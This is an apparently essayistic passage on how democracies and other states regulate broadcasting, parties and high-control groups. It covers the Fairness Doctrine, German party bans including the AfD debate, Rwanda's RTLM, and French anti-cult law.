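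Equal time for candidates is a separate and simpler rule, which dates from the 1927 act. If a station lets one candidate use its airtime, it must offer the same opportunity to every other legally qualified candidate for that office, and it may not censor what they say. The original rule also let a station refuse airtime to all of them. In 1959 Congress exempted news programmes from equal time but left them subject to the Fairness Doctrine. Equal time is the easiest of these rules to defend because officials need little judgement to apply it.

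Viewers could also use the licensing system. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, blacked out network news about the civil rights movement and kept Black speakers off the air. When its licence came up for renewal in 1964, a coalition that included the United Church of Christ objected. The station offered its logs as evidence that it served the Black community well, but the coalition had secretly analysed the broadcasts and showed that the logs were wrong. The FCC renewed the licence anyway. In 1966 an appeals court ordered it to hold a public hearing, and Judge Warren Burger wrote that a broadcast licence is "a public trust". The owner eventually lost the licence. This is probably the best result the public interest standard ever produced, though a court had to force the regulator to act.

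### The reasoning of *Red Lion*

The Supreme Court's 1969 ruling on the Fairness Doctrine arose from a radio broadcast in November 1964. WGCB, a Pennsylvania station, carried a 15-minute talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a critical book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free airtime to reply. The station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time.

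The Court upheld the order without dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so nobody has a constitutional right to a licence. The government could therefore have made applicants share a frequency, each with part of the day or week. Making a single licensee give airtime to someone it has attacked is a smaller intrusion than that. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* quotes the conclusion that the right of viewers and listeners, and not that of broadcasters, "is paramount". The broadcasters replied that stations would avoid controversy if each attack cost them free airtime. White thought this speculative and said the Court could reconsider if it happened. (The FCC later decided that it had, and dropped the doctrine.)

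The weak step in this argument is the move from sharing airtime to a right of reply. A station that must share its frequency loses the same hours whatever it broadcasts, but a right of reply takes time from it only when it criticises somebody, which gives it a reason to avoid criticism. The Supreme Court upheld the right of reply for broadcasters, but in 1974 it refused to let Florida impose a similar right on a newspaper. The only ground for treating the two cases differently is the claim that broadcasting is a special medium.

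### Britain's single broadcaster and West Germany's councils

Britain avoided choosing among broadcasters by having only one. The BBC has operated under a royal charter since the 1920s, with a duty to inform, educate and entertain. According to a 1946 account by the American Historical Association, the Cabinet appointed its governors, Parliament had ultimate responsibility, and the charter came up for renewal every ten years. This system kept out advertisers and private owners, and ministers had no private stations whose licences they could threaten. But a speaker the BBC turned down had no other station to go to until commercial television arrived in the 1950s. The system also depended a good deal on self-restraint, because the politicians the BBC reported on chose its governors and set its terms. Politicians still set its terms, and the present charter expires at the end of 2027.

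West Germany could not rely on self-restraint, because the Nazis had inherited a radio system already under state control. After the war the Allies split broadcasting among the regional states, the Länder, so that no government could seize all of it. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tried to get round this in 1960 by founding a federally owned television company, and several Länder sued. In February 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that broadcasting was a matter for the Länder. It also ruled that the constitution's guarantee of free broadcasting forbids handing the medium to the state or to any single social group, and requires that all significant groups in society have a say in how a broadcaster is run. The Court relied on the shortage of frequencies and the high cost of broadcasting, much as White did eight years later, but it applied the argument to the government as well as to private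 owners. The Länder then set up their own national channel, ZDF.

The groups are represented on governing boards, whose members come from political parties and from bodies such as trade unions and professional associations. The weak point was always the parties' influence. After conservative politicians on one ZDF board blocked a new contract for the channel's chief editor in 2009, two German states went to the Constitutional Court to challenge the boards' rules. At the time, nearly half the members of ZDF's two boards had ties to politics or the state, according to DW's *Court* (2014).

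In March 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court (2014) capped that share at one third and ruled that members of the executive may not have a decisive influence over who fills the other seats. The Länder had until June 2015 to pass new rules, and they did. In an interview (Grimm and Maier, 2014), the former constitutional judge Dieter Grimm said that a limited role for politicians on the boards can be justified because the state founds and funds the broadcasters and must guarantee that broadcasting does its job. *Mainz*, a statement by the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, called the reform inadequate. Critics also point out that members who formally represent civil society often share the politics of the party members beside them, which a quota can do little to change.

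### Ownership instead of messages

Many modern defenders of regulation have little interest in reviving the Fairness Doctrine. They think ownership of the medium matters more, because owners decide every day which messages get on the air. Victor Pickard, a media scholar, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that American regulators in the 1940s already saw this and worried about concentrated commercial power over the news as well as scarce frequencies. Pickard says that leaving a few companies in charge leads to "market censorship", in which the pursuit of advertising revenue predictably filters out some views. On this account, press freedom includes the public's freedom to hear a range of voices, and a government can violate it by failing to act.

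The model for this approach is the FCC's action against the radio networks. Fly's commission found that the contracts NBC and CBS imposed on local stations prevented them from choosing their own programmes, and it refused to license stations that signed such contracts. It also made NBC give up one of its two networks, which became ABC, whose licences the FCC targeted in 2026. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the case would have been "wholly different" if the FCC had chosen among applicants by their political views.

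A rule about contracts or ownership has a clear advantage over a rule about balance because nobody in government has to listen to the programmes. But it can still favour some stations over others, as the early engineering rules had favoured commercial ones. John also writes that President Roosevelt wanted to stop newspaper publishers from owning stations because he expected better treatment from radio than from the press.

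### If frequencies are no longer scarce

The most common objection today is that the argument from scarcity is out of date, because cable and the internet ended the shortage of channels and anyone can now publish to the world for next to nothing. The economist Ronald Coase made a more radical objection in 1959. He pointed out that nearly everything is scarce, including paper, and that the government could have sold frequencies as it sells land, without asking what the buyers intended to say. In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* that scarcity was not yet "entirely a thing of the past", but channels have become far less scarce since then, which strengthens the objectors' case.

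One reply is that a broadcast licence is still a valuable public grant, to which a government may attach conditions. That is true, but it justifies charging a fee at least as well as it justifies regulating programmes. German judges have a better reply, which is that an open market in broadcasting can still leave a few owners with most of the influence over opinion, and that this is hard to reverse. They have continued to require pluralism on this ground since the shortage ended, including in the 2014 ruling, when German viewers had more channels than they could watch.

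American defenders say much the same about platforms. They argue that attention is now the scarce resource and a handful of companies control it, since a video that YouTube removes has few other ways to reach an audience of that size. This description is persuasive, but if the problem is concentration, the obvious remedy is competition law, which *Comparative Media Regulation* prefers to content rules in the American case. The old bargain also doesn't carry over to platforms, because broadcasters accepted public duties in exchange for a frequency that only the government could give them, and platforms don't need one.

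## The view that a state may ban propaganda and movements that threaten it

Supporters of militant democracy argue that a democracy may restrict the freedoms of a movement that would end open competition for an audience, even before the movement has broken any law. Balance rules and ownership limits, by contrast, assume that everyone competing will let the competition continue. Governments that are not liberal democracies make a very similar argument for restrictions, based on public order and sovereignty, so supporters of militant democracy have to explain how their version differs.

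### Loewenstein's case against tolerance

This view is called militant democracy, after Karl Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). He was a German lawyer of Jewish descent who had left for the United States after Hitler took power, and he wanted to explain how a party that despised elections had got into office largely by legal means.

He answered that fascism was a technique for taking power and hardly a doctrine. A fascist party claims the same rights of speech, press and assembly as any other. It uses its seats to make parliament unworkable and then blames democracy for the chaos. The stewards at its meetings grow into a uniformed private army. The uniforms frighten ordinary citizens and give members a comradeship that normal parties can't match, and clashes with the police supply martyrs. All this needs publicity, whereas older revolutionaries had worked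 in secret, so states had laws against secret societies but none against a movement that advertised itself.

Loewenstein had no faith in counter-speech. He thought constitutional government could appeal only to reason, and that it would look ridiculous if it tried to compete with fascists in stirring up emotion. That left legislation, which he wanted democracies to pass early and enforce, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". Germany's Weimar Republic was his warning. Its ban on political uniforms in 1932 lasted less than two months, and he thought it had been impossible to enforce even then, because the state governments responsible for enforcing it were so divided politically. (The republic did ban Nazi newspapers repeatedly, which complicates his picture of a passive state.)

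Loewenstein recognized the objection that suppressed ideas tend to survive. Bismarck's law against the socialists and the tsar's ban on the communists had both failed. He replied that socialism was an idea but fascism was only a technique, which a state could defeat by taking away its tools. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he himself described fascist movements across Europe as sharing antisemitism, extreme nationalism, hatred of Marxism and a belief in rule by a single leader. Those shared beliefs look a good deal like an ideology, and if fascism is one, his own examples of failed bans suggest that a ban will only delay it.

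*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) describes fourteen groups of laws that European democracies had already passed. The most far-reaching laws banned subversive parties, confiscated their property and forbade members to refound them under another name. Others prohibited uniforms, private militias and illegal weapons, punished incitement against a race or creed, removed subversive deputies from parliament and set up a political police.

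Many of these laws target conduct, and even a civil libertarian could accept a ban on private armies. But Loewenstein also approved of laws against disparaging democratic institutions, though he conceded that the border between slander and fair criticism was "exceedingly dim". He reported without complaint that most countries treated membership of a banned group as enough to prove guilt, even if the member didn't know the group's aims.

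Loewenstein's best example was Finland, which used the same laws first against communists and then, in 1932, against the far-right Lapua movement after it attempted an armed uprising. Finland was still a democracy when he wrote. He also praised Estonia, where Konstantin Päts had used emergency powers against a far-right movement in 1934 and then ruled through a single party. Loewenstein expected democracy to return soon, but Päts kept the other parties banned until the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

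Loewenstein was willing to call the system he wanted "authoritarian" democracy. Critics have focused on the phrase, and The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?*, an essay on a political science blog, attributes it to his failure to give militant democracy a systematic moral justification. The historian Udi Greenberg goes further. His work, as summarised in e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US*, links the idea's influence to the American government's actions during the Second World War, when the government held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans in preventive detention.

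### Germany's party bans

After the war, militant democracy became a central part of European constitutional law. Modern defenders such as Netanel (2023), in *Applying Militant Democracy to Defend Against Social Media Harms*, argue that restrictions on speech must be proportionate and aimed narrowly at palpable threats, a condition that Loewenstein never made clear.

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, allows a ban on parties whose aims, or whose adherents' behaviour, show that they seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or endanger the state's existence. Only the federal government or either chamber of parliament, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat (which represents the states), may request a ban, and the Federal Constitutional Court decides. The court has banned two parties in 75 years (Tageblatt, *Debatte über AfD-Verbot*, 2026).

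The Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. The Federal Constitutional Court banned it the following year and took away its deputies' seats. The case for banning the Communist Party of Germany was much weaker. The government applied for a ban in 1951, but by the time the Court granted it in August 1956, the party had fallen to 2.2 per cent of the national vote and lost its seats in the Bundestag. The Court held that a party could be banned even if it had little chance of achieving its aims. Over the 1950s and 1960s, German courts convicted several thousand people for communist activity.

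The National Democratic Party (NPD), on the far right, escaped twice. The first application, in 2001, failed mainly because the domestic intelligence service had informants among the party's leaders, as Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, explains. A court could hardly tell which of the party's aims were its own. The Bundesrat tried again once the authorities had withdrawn the informants, and in January 2017 the judges unanimously refused. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) sets out the test in three steps:

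1. **Aims.** The party must aim to damage or abolish at least one core principle, namely human dignity, democracy or the rule of law. The NPD did, because it wanted a state for ethnic Germans only and denied everyone else equal rights.
2. **Action.** It must work towards those aims actively and systematically, since a ban "is not a means for prohibiting views or an ideology". The NPD did this too.
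3. **Potentiality.** There must be specific and weighty signs that it might succeed. Here the application failed. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members, had never kept a lasting place in a state parliament and had no allies. The police and the criminal courts could deal with its members' intimidation of their neighbours.

With the third step the Court openly abandoned its 1956 standard. The test is still far looser than the American incitement test, because the party need not plan violence or create a specific danger. The Court also said that proportionality has no separate place in these cases, even though the headnotes to the judgment call a ban the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" (Federal Constitutional Court, 2017). Parliament soon allowed the Court to take a milder measure, cutting off state funding to parties with such aims, whatever their prospects. In January 2024 the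 Court cut off funding to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years.

The potentiality requirement protects parties too weak to pose a threat. It also means that the state can ban a party only once a great many people vote for it, which is the difficulty Germany now has with the Alternative for Germany (AfD). The AfD opposes immigration and leads national opinion polls, according to Chronicle.lu's *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). It took 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. On 8 December the state parliament elected the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, who became the first far-right politician to lead a German state government since the Second World War (Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt*, 2026).

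The same day, ten of the sixteen states called for an open-ended review of whether a ban on the AfD could succeed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026). Nobody had yet applied to the Court for a ban. The party's co-leader Alice Weidel expects an application in 2027, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Sie werden es probieren* (2026).

The AfD's potential to achieve its aims is no longer in much doubt, so the legal argument is mostly about what those aims are. In June the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a group that usually goes to court to defend civil liberties, published about 1,500 pages of evidence that the AfD attacks human dignity and democracy. AfD Verbot Jetzt's *Kampagne für ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, the website of an alliance campaigning for a ban, argues that only political will is now missing. In August more than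 a thousand jurists signed an open letter asking for proceedings without delay (n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026).

Opponents of banning the AfD mostly object on practical grounds. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running record of the dispute, reports that the Hessian premier Boris Rhein warned a case could take years and still fail, and that the Bavarian leader Markus Söder fears making the party a martyr. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski adds that a ban would not address voters' concerns about migration and the economy. In a poll in May, 47 per cent of Germans opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

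Two senior politicians, Cem Özdemir and Boris Pistorius, have proposed acting only against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, starting with four eastern state branches. This is the most defensible version of the proposal, because evidence about a radical branch may not apply to every member. But the four branches include Saxony-Anhalt's, which now leads the state government.

### Rwanda's radio station

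Rwanda offers the strongest evidence against waiting to ban dangerous propaganda. It had months at most to act, while German lawyers can argue for years about whether to ban a party. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on the air in July 1993, during a conflict between the Hutu-led government and a mostly Tutsi rebel army. Its founders included close allies of President Juvénal Habyarimana. The station won listeners with popular music, jokes and phone calls, and mixed in warnings that the Tutsi planned to enslave the Hutu. Presenters called the rebels, and often Tutsi in general, *inyenzi*, or cockroaches.

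On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and the genocide began within hours. RTLM's presenters now read out names, addresses and number plates, and encouraged the men killing people at roadblocks. In June one of them, Kantano Habimana, told listeners to identify the enemy by appearance: "Just look at his small nose and then break it." In about a hundred days the killers murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Researchers disagree about how many of these deaths the station caused.

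The Rwandan state already had the legal authority to act against RTLM, but the law was ineffective because the people closest to the president were behind the propaganda. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, summoned the station's directors in November 1993 and again in February 1994 and told them to stop inciting ethnic hatred. They ignored him, and soldiers killed him on 7 April.

That left it to outsiders to act against the station. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, wanted someone to jam it, and the United States had aircraft that could. On 5 May Frank Wisner, a senior Pentagon official, advised the White House against jamming in a memo, calling it "ineffective and expensive". He wrote that it would cost about $8,500 per flight hour, that the aircraft would need protected airspace and that mountains would weaken the signal. He also mentioned complications under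 international law, and suggested using aircraft to help deliver relief instead. State Department lawyers pointed to America's commitment to free speech.

Only the military objections to jamming hold up. At the price Wisner quoted, keeping an aircraft in the air day and night for a hundred days would have cost about $20 million. The free speech objection is the weakest. Even the incitement test does not protect a broadcaster who sends armed men after named victims, and the Genocide Convention of 1948 makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime in itself. Jamming would also have been easy to reverse. The decision not to jam reflected Washington's reluctance to get involved in Rwanda at all more than any principle about speech.

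In the Media Case, a UN tribunal later tried two of RTLM's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and Hassan Ngeze, who edited the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide and incitement to genocide, among other crimes. They considered some speech about ethnicity legitimate, such as Barayagwiza's on-air account of the discrimination he suffered as a Hutu child.

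In November 2007 the appeals judges narrowed the test for direct incitement to genocide. They held that hateful speech alone is not enough. The speaker has to call for the crime, although the call may be indirect if the intended audience would clearly understand it. The judges found that the prosecution had not proved incitement to genocide in any RTLM broadcast before 6 April 1994. The later broadcasts did meet the test, and Nahimana stayed in prison because he had failed to stop them. The judges reduced all three sentences to between 30 and 35 years.

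The judges did allow a second basis for prosecution, accepting that hate speech during a campaign of mass violence can form part of the crime of persecution. One of them, Theodor Meron, dissented on this point because he thought it endangered protected speech.

The ruling seems right as criminal law, but it suggests that a narrow definition of incitement may not be enough to prevent a massacre. RTLM spent nine months preparing its audience. Even with every recording it could obtain and years to study them, the tribunal found the crime only in broadcasts made after the killing had started. Militant democracy would have allowed a willing state to act during those nine months.

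### The argument from sovereignty and public order

Loewenstein thought that a democracy could apparently do nothing about radio propaganda from abroad. For forty years from 1948, the Soviet Union broadcast noise on the frequencies of the Voice of America and later of the BBC, Radio Liberty and others. Its diplomats argued that each state has the right to control what enters its territory, and that foreign stations addressing Soviet citizens in their own languages were interfering in its internal affairs. In 1972 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would have required a country's consent for satellite television broadcasts into its territory.

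The complaint had some basis, since these were government-funded stations with political aims. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, some broadcasts on the American-funded Radio Free Europe gave the rebels tactical advice and encouraged them to expect Western help. But the timing of the jamming suggests that Moscow wanted to block outside news when Soviet citizens had most reason to want it. Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America and the BBC in 1963, started again when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, stopped in 1973 and resumed in 1980 as strikes spread through Poland.

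China's government used the argument from public order against a domestic movement, Falun Gong. Li Hongzhi founded it in 1992, and it combines meditation exercises with moral and spiritual teaching. By the late 1990s it had tens of millions of followers, by the government's estimate. On 25 April 1999 about 10,000 of them stood quietly around the leadership compound in Beijing to protest against arrests in another city. They threatened nobody, but the security services had not expected them. In July the Ministry of Civil Affairs banned the movement's organisation, and the police forbade followers to gather, display its symbols or petition against the ban.

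Officials said that Falun Gong had caused more than 1,400 deaths by discouraging people from taking medicine, and that it endangered social stability. Li did teach that illness has spiritual causes, so the medical concern had some basis. The government could have addressed it by warning patients or prosecuting people over particular deaths, but instead sent followers to labour camps without trial. The legislature passed its decision against "heretical" organisations in October, three months after the ban, and the Supreme People's Court told judges to handle the cases under the leadership of Communist Party committees.

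Russia followed legal forms more closely. A 2006 amendment to its 2002 law on extremism allows a group to be classed as extremist without any link to violence. Proclaiming the superiority of one's own religion can be enough. On 20 April 2017 the Supreme Court granted the Justice Ministry's request to declare the Jehovah's Witnesses' national centre and 395 local organisations extremist, dissolve them and seize their property. The ministry's lawyers said that the group threatened citizens' rights and public order. The Witnesses, some 170,000 people in Russia, refuse military service and stay out of politics. Courts have since imprisoned many of them for continuing to meet and pray.

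The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* on 7 June 2022 that the ban on Jehovah's Witnesses violated freedom of religion, expression and association. The judges said that Russian law defined extremism so broadly that it covered peaceful preaching, and that believers may claim their faith is better than others. Russian courts had relied on experts chosen by the authorities and had pointed to nothing that incited violence or hatred. The Court told Russia to drop the prosecutions, release the prisoners and either return the property or pay about €60 million. The lower house of the Russian parliament passed a bill that same day to stop carrying out the Court's new rulings, and President Putin signed it four days later.

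### Whether the two versions really differ

Supporters of militant democracy point to independent courts, evidence of a real threat and a route back for those the state has banned.

Court independence best distinguishes the cases. A court backed every ban that Germany or Russia imposed, so a court's involvement alone is weak evidence of independence. Better evidence is that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has turned down the government's side twice over the same party. The Russian judges granted the ministry's request in 2017, and the Chinese authorities banned Falun Gong without going to court.

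Evidence of a threat distinguishes today's German law from the Russian ban much better than it distinguishes the German law of 1956. Unlike the Jehovah's Witnesses, the Communist Party wanted to replace the constitutional order, but it had no realistic chance of doing so, and the judges considered that irrelevant. In 1957 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints to Strasbourg, also rejected the party's case, on the ground that the European Convention does not protect people who seek to destroy its freedoms.

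The European Court of Human Rights has since been stricter with governments that ban parties. In 1998 it ruled against Turkey for dissolving a communist party that had barely begun to operate. In 2003 it accepted Turkey's ban on the Islamist Welfare Party because that party had led a government and could carry out its programme. The court also asks whether a ban is proportionate, which German judges do not consider, so the AfD could challenge a German ban there on that ground.

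The democratic version of this view is weakest in giving banned parties a **route back**. German law forbids replacement organisations and has no procedure for a banned party to show that it has changed. In both Germany and Turkey, banned movements returned more through politics than through law. The German communists returned in 1968 only because the government chose to tolerate a new party with a slightly different name. Former members of Turkey's banned Welfare Party founded the party that has governed the country since 2002.

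So the distinction holds, but it depends almost entirely on institutions, which a movement that wins power can change. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, doubt that the old techniques suit democracies that now tend to die slowly, "by a thousand cuts". A party ban is no use against an elected government that replaces the judges. Germany tried to guard against this in December 2024, when parliament wrote the Constitutional Court's size and its judges' twelve-year terms into the Basic Law. It did not add the rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds majority, so an ordinary majority in the Bundestag can still change that rule.

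## The view that the state should protect people from groups that control their members

Many former members of high-control groups, and their families, want the state to protect individuals from groups they have already joined, whereas militant democracy protects a constitution from its enemies. They argue that a person can join freely and, after months of isolation and pressure, be unable to leave. If they are right, the civil libertarian's answer that adults may join what they like relies on a freedom the member has lost. But it is hard to know who has lost it, because to outsiders a member who can't leave looks much like one who doesn't want to.

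### Jonestown and the Solar Temple

Jim Jones, an American preacher, built up the Peoples Temple in Indiana and California on a message of racial equality and help for the poor. In 1977 he moved many of his followers to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Relatives complained that he was holding people there, but US consular officials who visited found nobody who would say so. In November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan went to investigate. Most residents told him they were happy, though about fifteen asked to leave with him. Jones's gunmen killed Ryan and four others at the airstrip, and Jones then told the residents to drink cyanide. In all, 918 people died, about 300 of them children.

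Jones had taken people's passports, posted armed guards and held rehearsals for mass suicide. On a tape from the last afternoon, one member, Christine Miller, argues that the children deserve to live, and others shout her down. The consular visits pose a problem for the view that the state should simply ask members what they want, because officials did ask, which was respectful, and learned very little from the answers.

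Congress held hearings but passed no law on cults. European governments acted later, after the deaths in the Solar Temple, a small esoteric order in Switzerland, France and Quebec whose leaders taught that death was a "transit" to another world. In October 1994, 53 people connected with it died in Switzerland and Quebec. Sixteen more died in the French Alps in December 1995, and five in Quebec in 1997. Killers had shot or drugged many of the victims, who included a three-month-old baby. Most members lived in ordinary homes and many had good jobs, so jungle isolation and armed guards, as at Jonestown, could not explain the deaths.

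### The theory of coercive persuasion

The theory used to explain such cases came from accounts of Chinese Communist prisons. An American journalist, Edward Hunter, popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, and it became famous when 21 American prisoners of the Korean War chose to go to China instead of home. In the mid-1950s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong who had been through what the Chinese called thought reform. His 1961 book lists eight features of the process, including control over everything a person hears and reads, compulsory confession, jargon that shuts down argument, and a doctrine that takes priority over the person's own experience. People often cite Lifton for more than he found, since few of the Westerners he interviewed kept their new beliefs for long after their release.

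Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist in California who had interviewed large numbers of former members, extended the idea to groups without prisons. In her account a group can do without walls if its leaders do the following:

- hide their aims and change the recruit one small step at a time;
- control the recruit's time and surroundings;
- make the recruit feel powerless;
- punish signs of the old self;
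- reward signs of the new one;
- allow no criticism of the doctrine.

The case for protection is most convincing when it doesn't rely on the claim that groups take control of their members' minds. Suppose a recruiter conceals which organisation she works for, and the recruit agrees to a weekend of discussion without knowing that a religion is behind it. By the time he learns the truth, he may have given up his job, his savings and most of his friends, and everyone advising him belongs to the group. He can still say no, but he would lose everything he has left. Courts already set aside a will if a carer wore down a dying patient to get it, and they don't have to decide that the patient had lost his mental capacity. On this argument, the state would be restoring the recruit's ability to choose rather than overriding his decision.

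The danger of the theory that some groups control their members is that any answer a member gives can be made to fit it. If she says she is content, a believer in the theory may count that as a symptom of control. This would have been right about some people at Jonestown but wrong about a great many nuns, and the theory provides no reliable way to distinguish the two cases.

### How the theory fared in American courts

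For a few years, some American judges acted on this view. Parents applied for temporary conservatorships, orders that put an adult in someone else's care, under laws meant mainly for frail old people. In 1977 a San Francisco judge gave parents custody of five adult members of the Unification Church, a religious movement that Sun Myung Moon had founded in South Korea in 1954. A California appeals court reversed the orders in *Katz v. Superior Court*. The statute covered anyone likely to be deceived by "artful or designing persons", and the court found this too vague to justify taking away an adult's liberty. The court also found that it could not decide whether a conversion was genuine without judging the faith itself. New York's legislature twice passed bills to allow such orders, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both.

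Other parents hired "deprogrammers" instead of going to court. These men and women seized the member and argued with them in a locked room until they renounced the group. The best known deprogrammer, Ted Patrick, went to prison for it. In 1995 a jury awarded nearly $5 million to Jason Scott, a young man whom deprogrammers had abducted to get him out of a Pentecostal church. The judgment bankrupted the Cult Awareness Network, then the main American organisation opposing such groups. Deprogrammers used isolation, exhaustion and relentless argument, the same methods whose effects they were trying to undo. Defenders of the practice said that deprogrammers stopped once the person could think again, but the deprogrammer decided when that was, and usually took agreement as the sign.

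Psychologists also reviewed the theory in the 1980s. The American Psychological Association had asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 the board responsible refused to accept the task force's report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board said it didn't have enough information to take a position on brainwashing, but defenders of the groups have treated its decision as a verdict that brainwashing doesn't exist.

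A year later former members won their most useful ruling, in a case brought by David Molko. In 1979 recruiters in San Francisco had approached Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, denied any religious connection and taken him to a farm. By the time he learned that his hosts belonged to the Unification Church, he was attached enough to stay and to give it $6,000. Deprogrammers grabbed him as he left the bar examination, and he later sued the church.

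In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the California Supreme Court let David Molko's fraud claim against the Unification Church go to a jury. It reasoned that holding a church liable for lying about its identity burdens its conduct but not its beliefs. Whether the church's pressure had left Molko unable to choose was a disputed question of fact, on which he could call experts. But the court rejected his false imprisonment claim because the threats he said had kept him in the church were threats of divine punishment.

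Federal judges were less receptive. Steven Fishman, on trial for mail fraud, wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology had subjected him to thought reform. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990) the judge excluded the theory. He accepted that scientists recognised the coercive persuasion of captives, but found that they did not generally accept that a group can do the same without physical force. After that, Americans seeking compensation from such groups had a much better chance if they alleged deception rather than thought reform, because a jury can establish what a recruiter said about his employer.

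### How many recruits stay

Most people exposed to the techniques in one study did not join, which suggests they were less powerful than some former members believed. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests through a Unification Church workshop programme in the United States and published the results in 1980. Seventy-four left after the first two days. Nine joined at the end of three weeks, and six of those were still members four months later.

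The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the same church in Britain for years and published *The Making of a Moonie* in 1984. She found that about nine in ten of the roughly one thousand people who went to its residential workshops around London in 1979 did not join, and most of those who did join left voluntarily within two years. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left controversial groups voluntarily, and only four of them said the group had brainwashed them. Other researchers found that former members who had gone through deprogramming were much more likely to say they had been brainwashed.

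These results refute the idea of an irresistible technique, though a method that turned nine strangers in a hundred into full-time unpaid workers would still be far more effective than most advertising. They also make it hard to justify seizing adult members, since most would have left anyway. They are less informative about the few who stay. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who thought his colleagues had dismissed the theory too quickly, argued that it had never been about recruitment. In his version, the group works on people who are already committed and makes leaving so emotionally painful that they can't face it. That is much closer to what happened at Jonestown, but much harder to test with attendance figures.

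Barker concluded that governments should rely on the ordinary criminal law and give the public better information. In 1988, with money from the British Home Office, she founded Inform, a research centre that answers enquiries from worried relatives. She thinks that official hostility tends to drive members further into a group, and that the word "cult" gives parents little information about the particular group their child has joined. Her critics, many of them parents and former members, objected that the Unification Church had paid her expenses at some of its conferences, and that observers invited by a group's leaders see it at its best. Her figures have held up better than the theory she was testing. However, better information comes too late to help someone who has already given away a house.

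### France: from a list to an offence

In 1995 the French National Assembly set up a commission of inquiry into cults. The commission adopted its report on 20 December, three days before searchers found the bodies of sixteen people from the Solar Temple in the Alps, a discovery that gave the report great weight. The report relied on police intelligence to name 173 groups as cults. The commission used ten indicators, such as mental destabilisation, exorbitant demands for money and a break with the family, and meeting one could be enough for a group to be named. It took evidence in secret and gave the groups no chance to answer.

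The list had no legal force, but people used it as if it did. Groups on it complained of lost bookings, lost jobs and trouble in custody cases. The Jehovah's Witnesses were on it, and tax officials later demanded some €45 million from them on members' donations. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that the tax violated the Witnesses' freedom of religion. Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin had already told officials in 2005 to stop relying on the list. A list of suspect groups seems plainly the wrong tool for this problem, because it casts suspicion on believers who have harmed nobody.

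An early draft of France's About-Picard law of 12 June 2001 included a crime of "mental manipulation". After churches and the national human rights commission objected, parliament instead widened an existing offence of exploiting the weak to cover people in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". The law also lets a civil court dissolve a group that creates such subjection, but only after final criminal convictions of the group or its leaders. Courts do not appear to have used that power.

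Few people have been convicted of exploiting subjection. The first, in 2004, was Arnaud Mussy, the leader of a small apocalyptic group near Nantes, after one follower killed himself and others tried to. He received a suspended sentence. Another defendant, Thierry Tilly, did not lead a religion. He convinced eleven members of an aristocratic family that conspirators were after them, kept them shut away for years and took about €4.5 million from them. An appeal court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2013. The government's anti-cult mission, Miviludes, received 4,020 reports in 2021 and 4,571 in 2024, far more than the number of court cases, but many were questions or requests for advice.

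In 2024 parliament went further with *LOI no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024*. Creating a state of subjection can now be a crime in itself, whereas the 2001 wording required somebody to exploit it.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting subjection (2001, kept in 2024) | Serious or repeated pressure, or techniques able to alter judgement, put the victim in subjection; the accused fraudulently abused that state; this led the victim to a gravely harmful act or omission | 3 years and €375,000 |
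| Placing or keeping someone in subjection (2024) | The same pressure or techniques; the accused created or prolonged the state; the result was serious damage to health, or a gravely harmful act or omission | 3 years and €375,000 |
| Provoking a sick person to refuse treatment (2024) | Pressure or repeated manoeuvres; the accused presented refusal as beneficial; medical knowledge shows it is manifestly likely to have particularly serious consequences | 1 year and €30,000, or 3 years and €45,000 if the person complies |
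| Provoking someone to adopt a dangerous practice (2024) | The accused presented it as therapeutic; it manifestly carries an immediate risk of death or of mutilating injury | The same as for refusing treatment |

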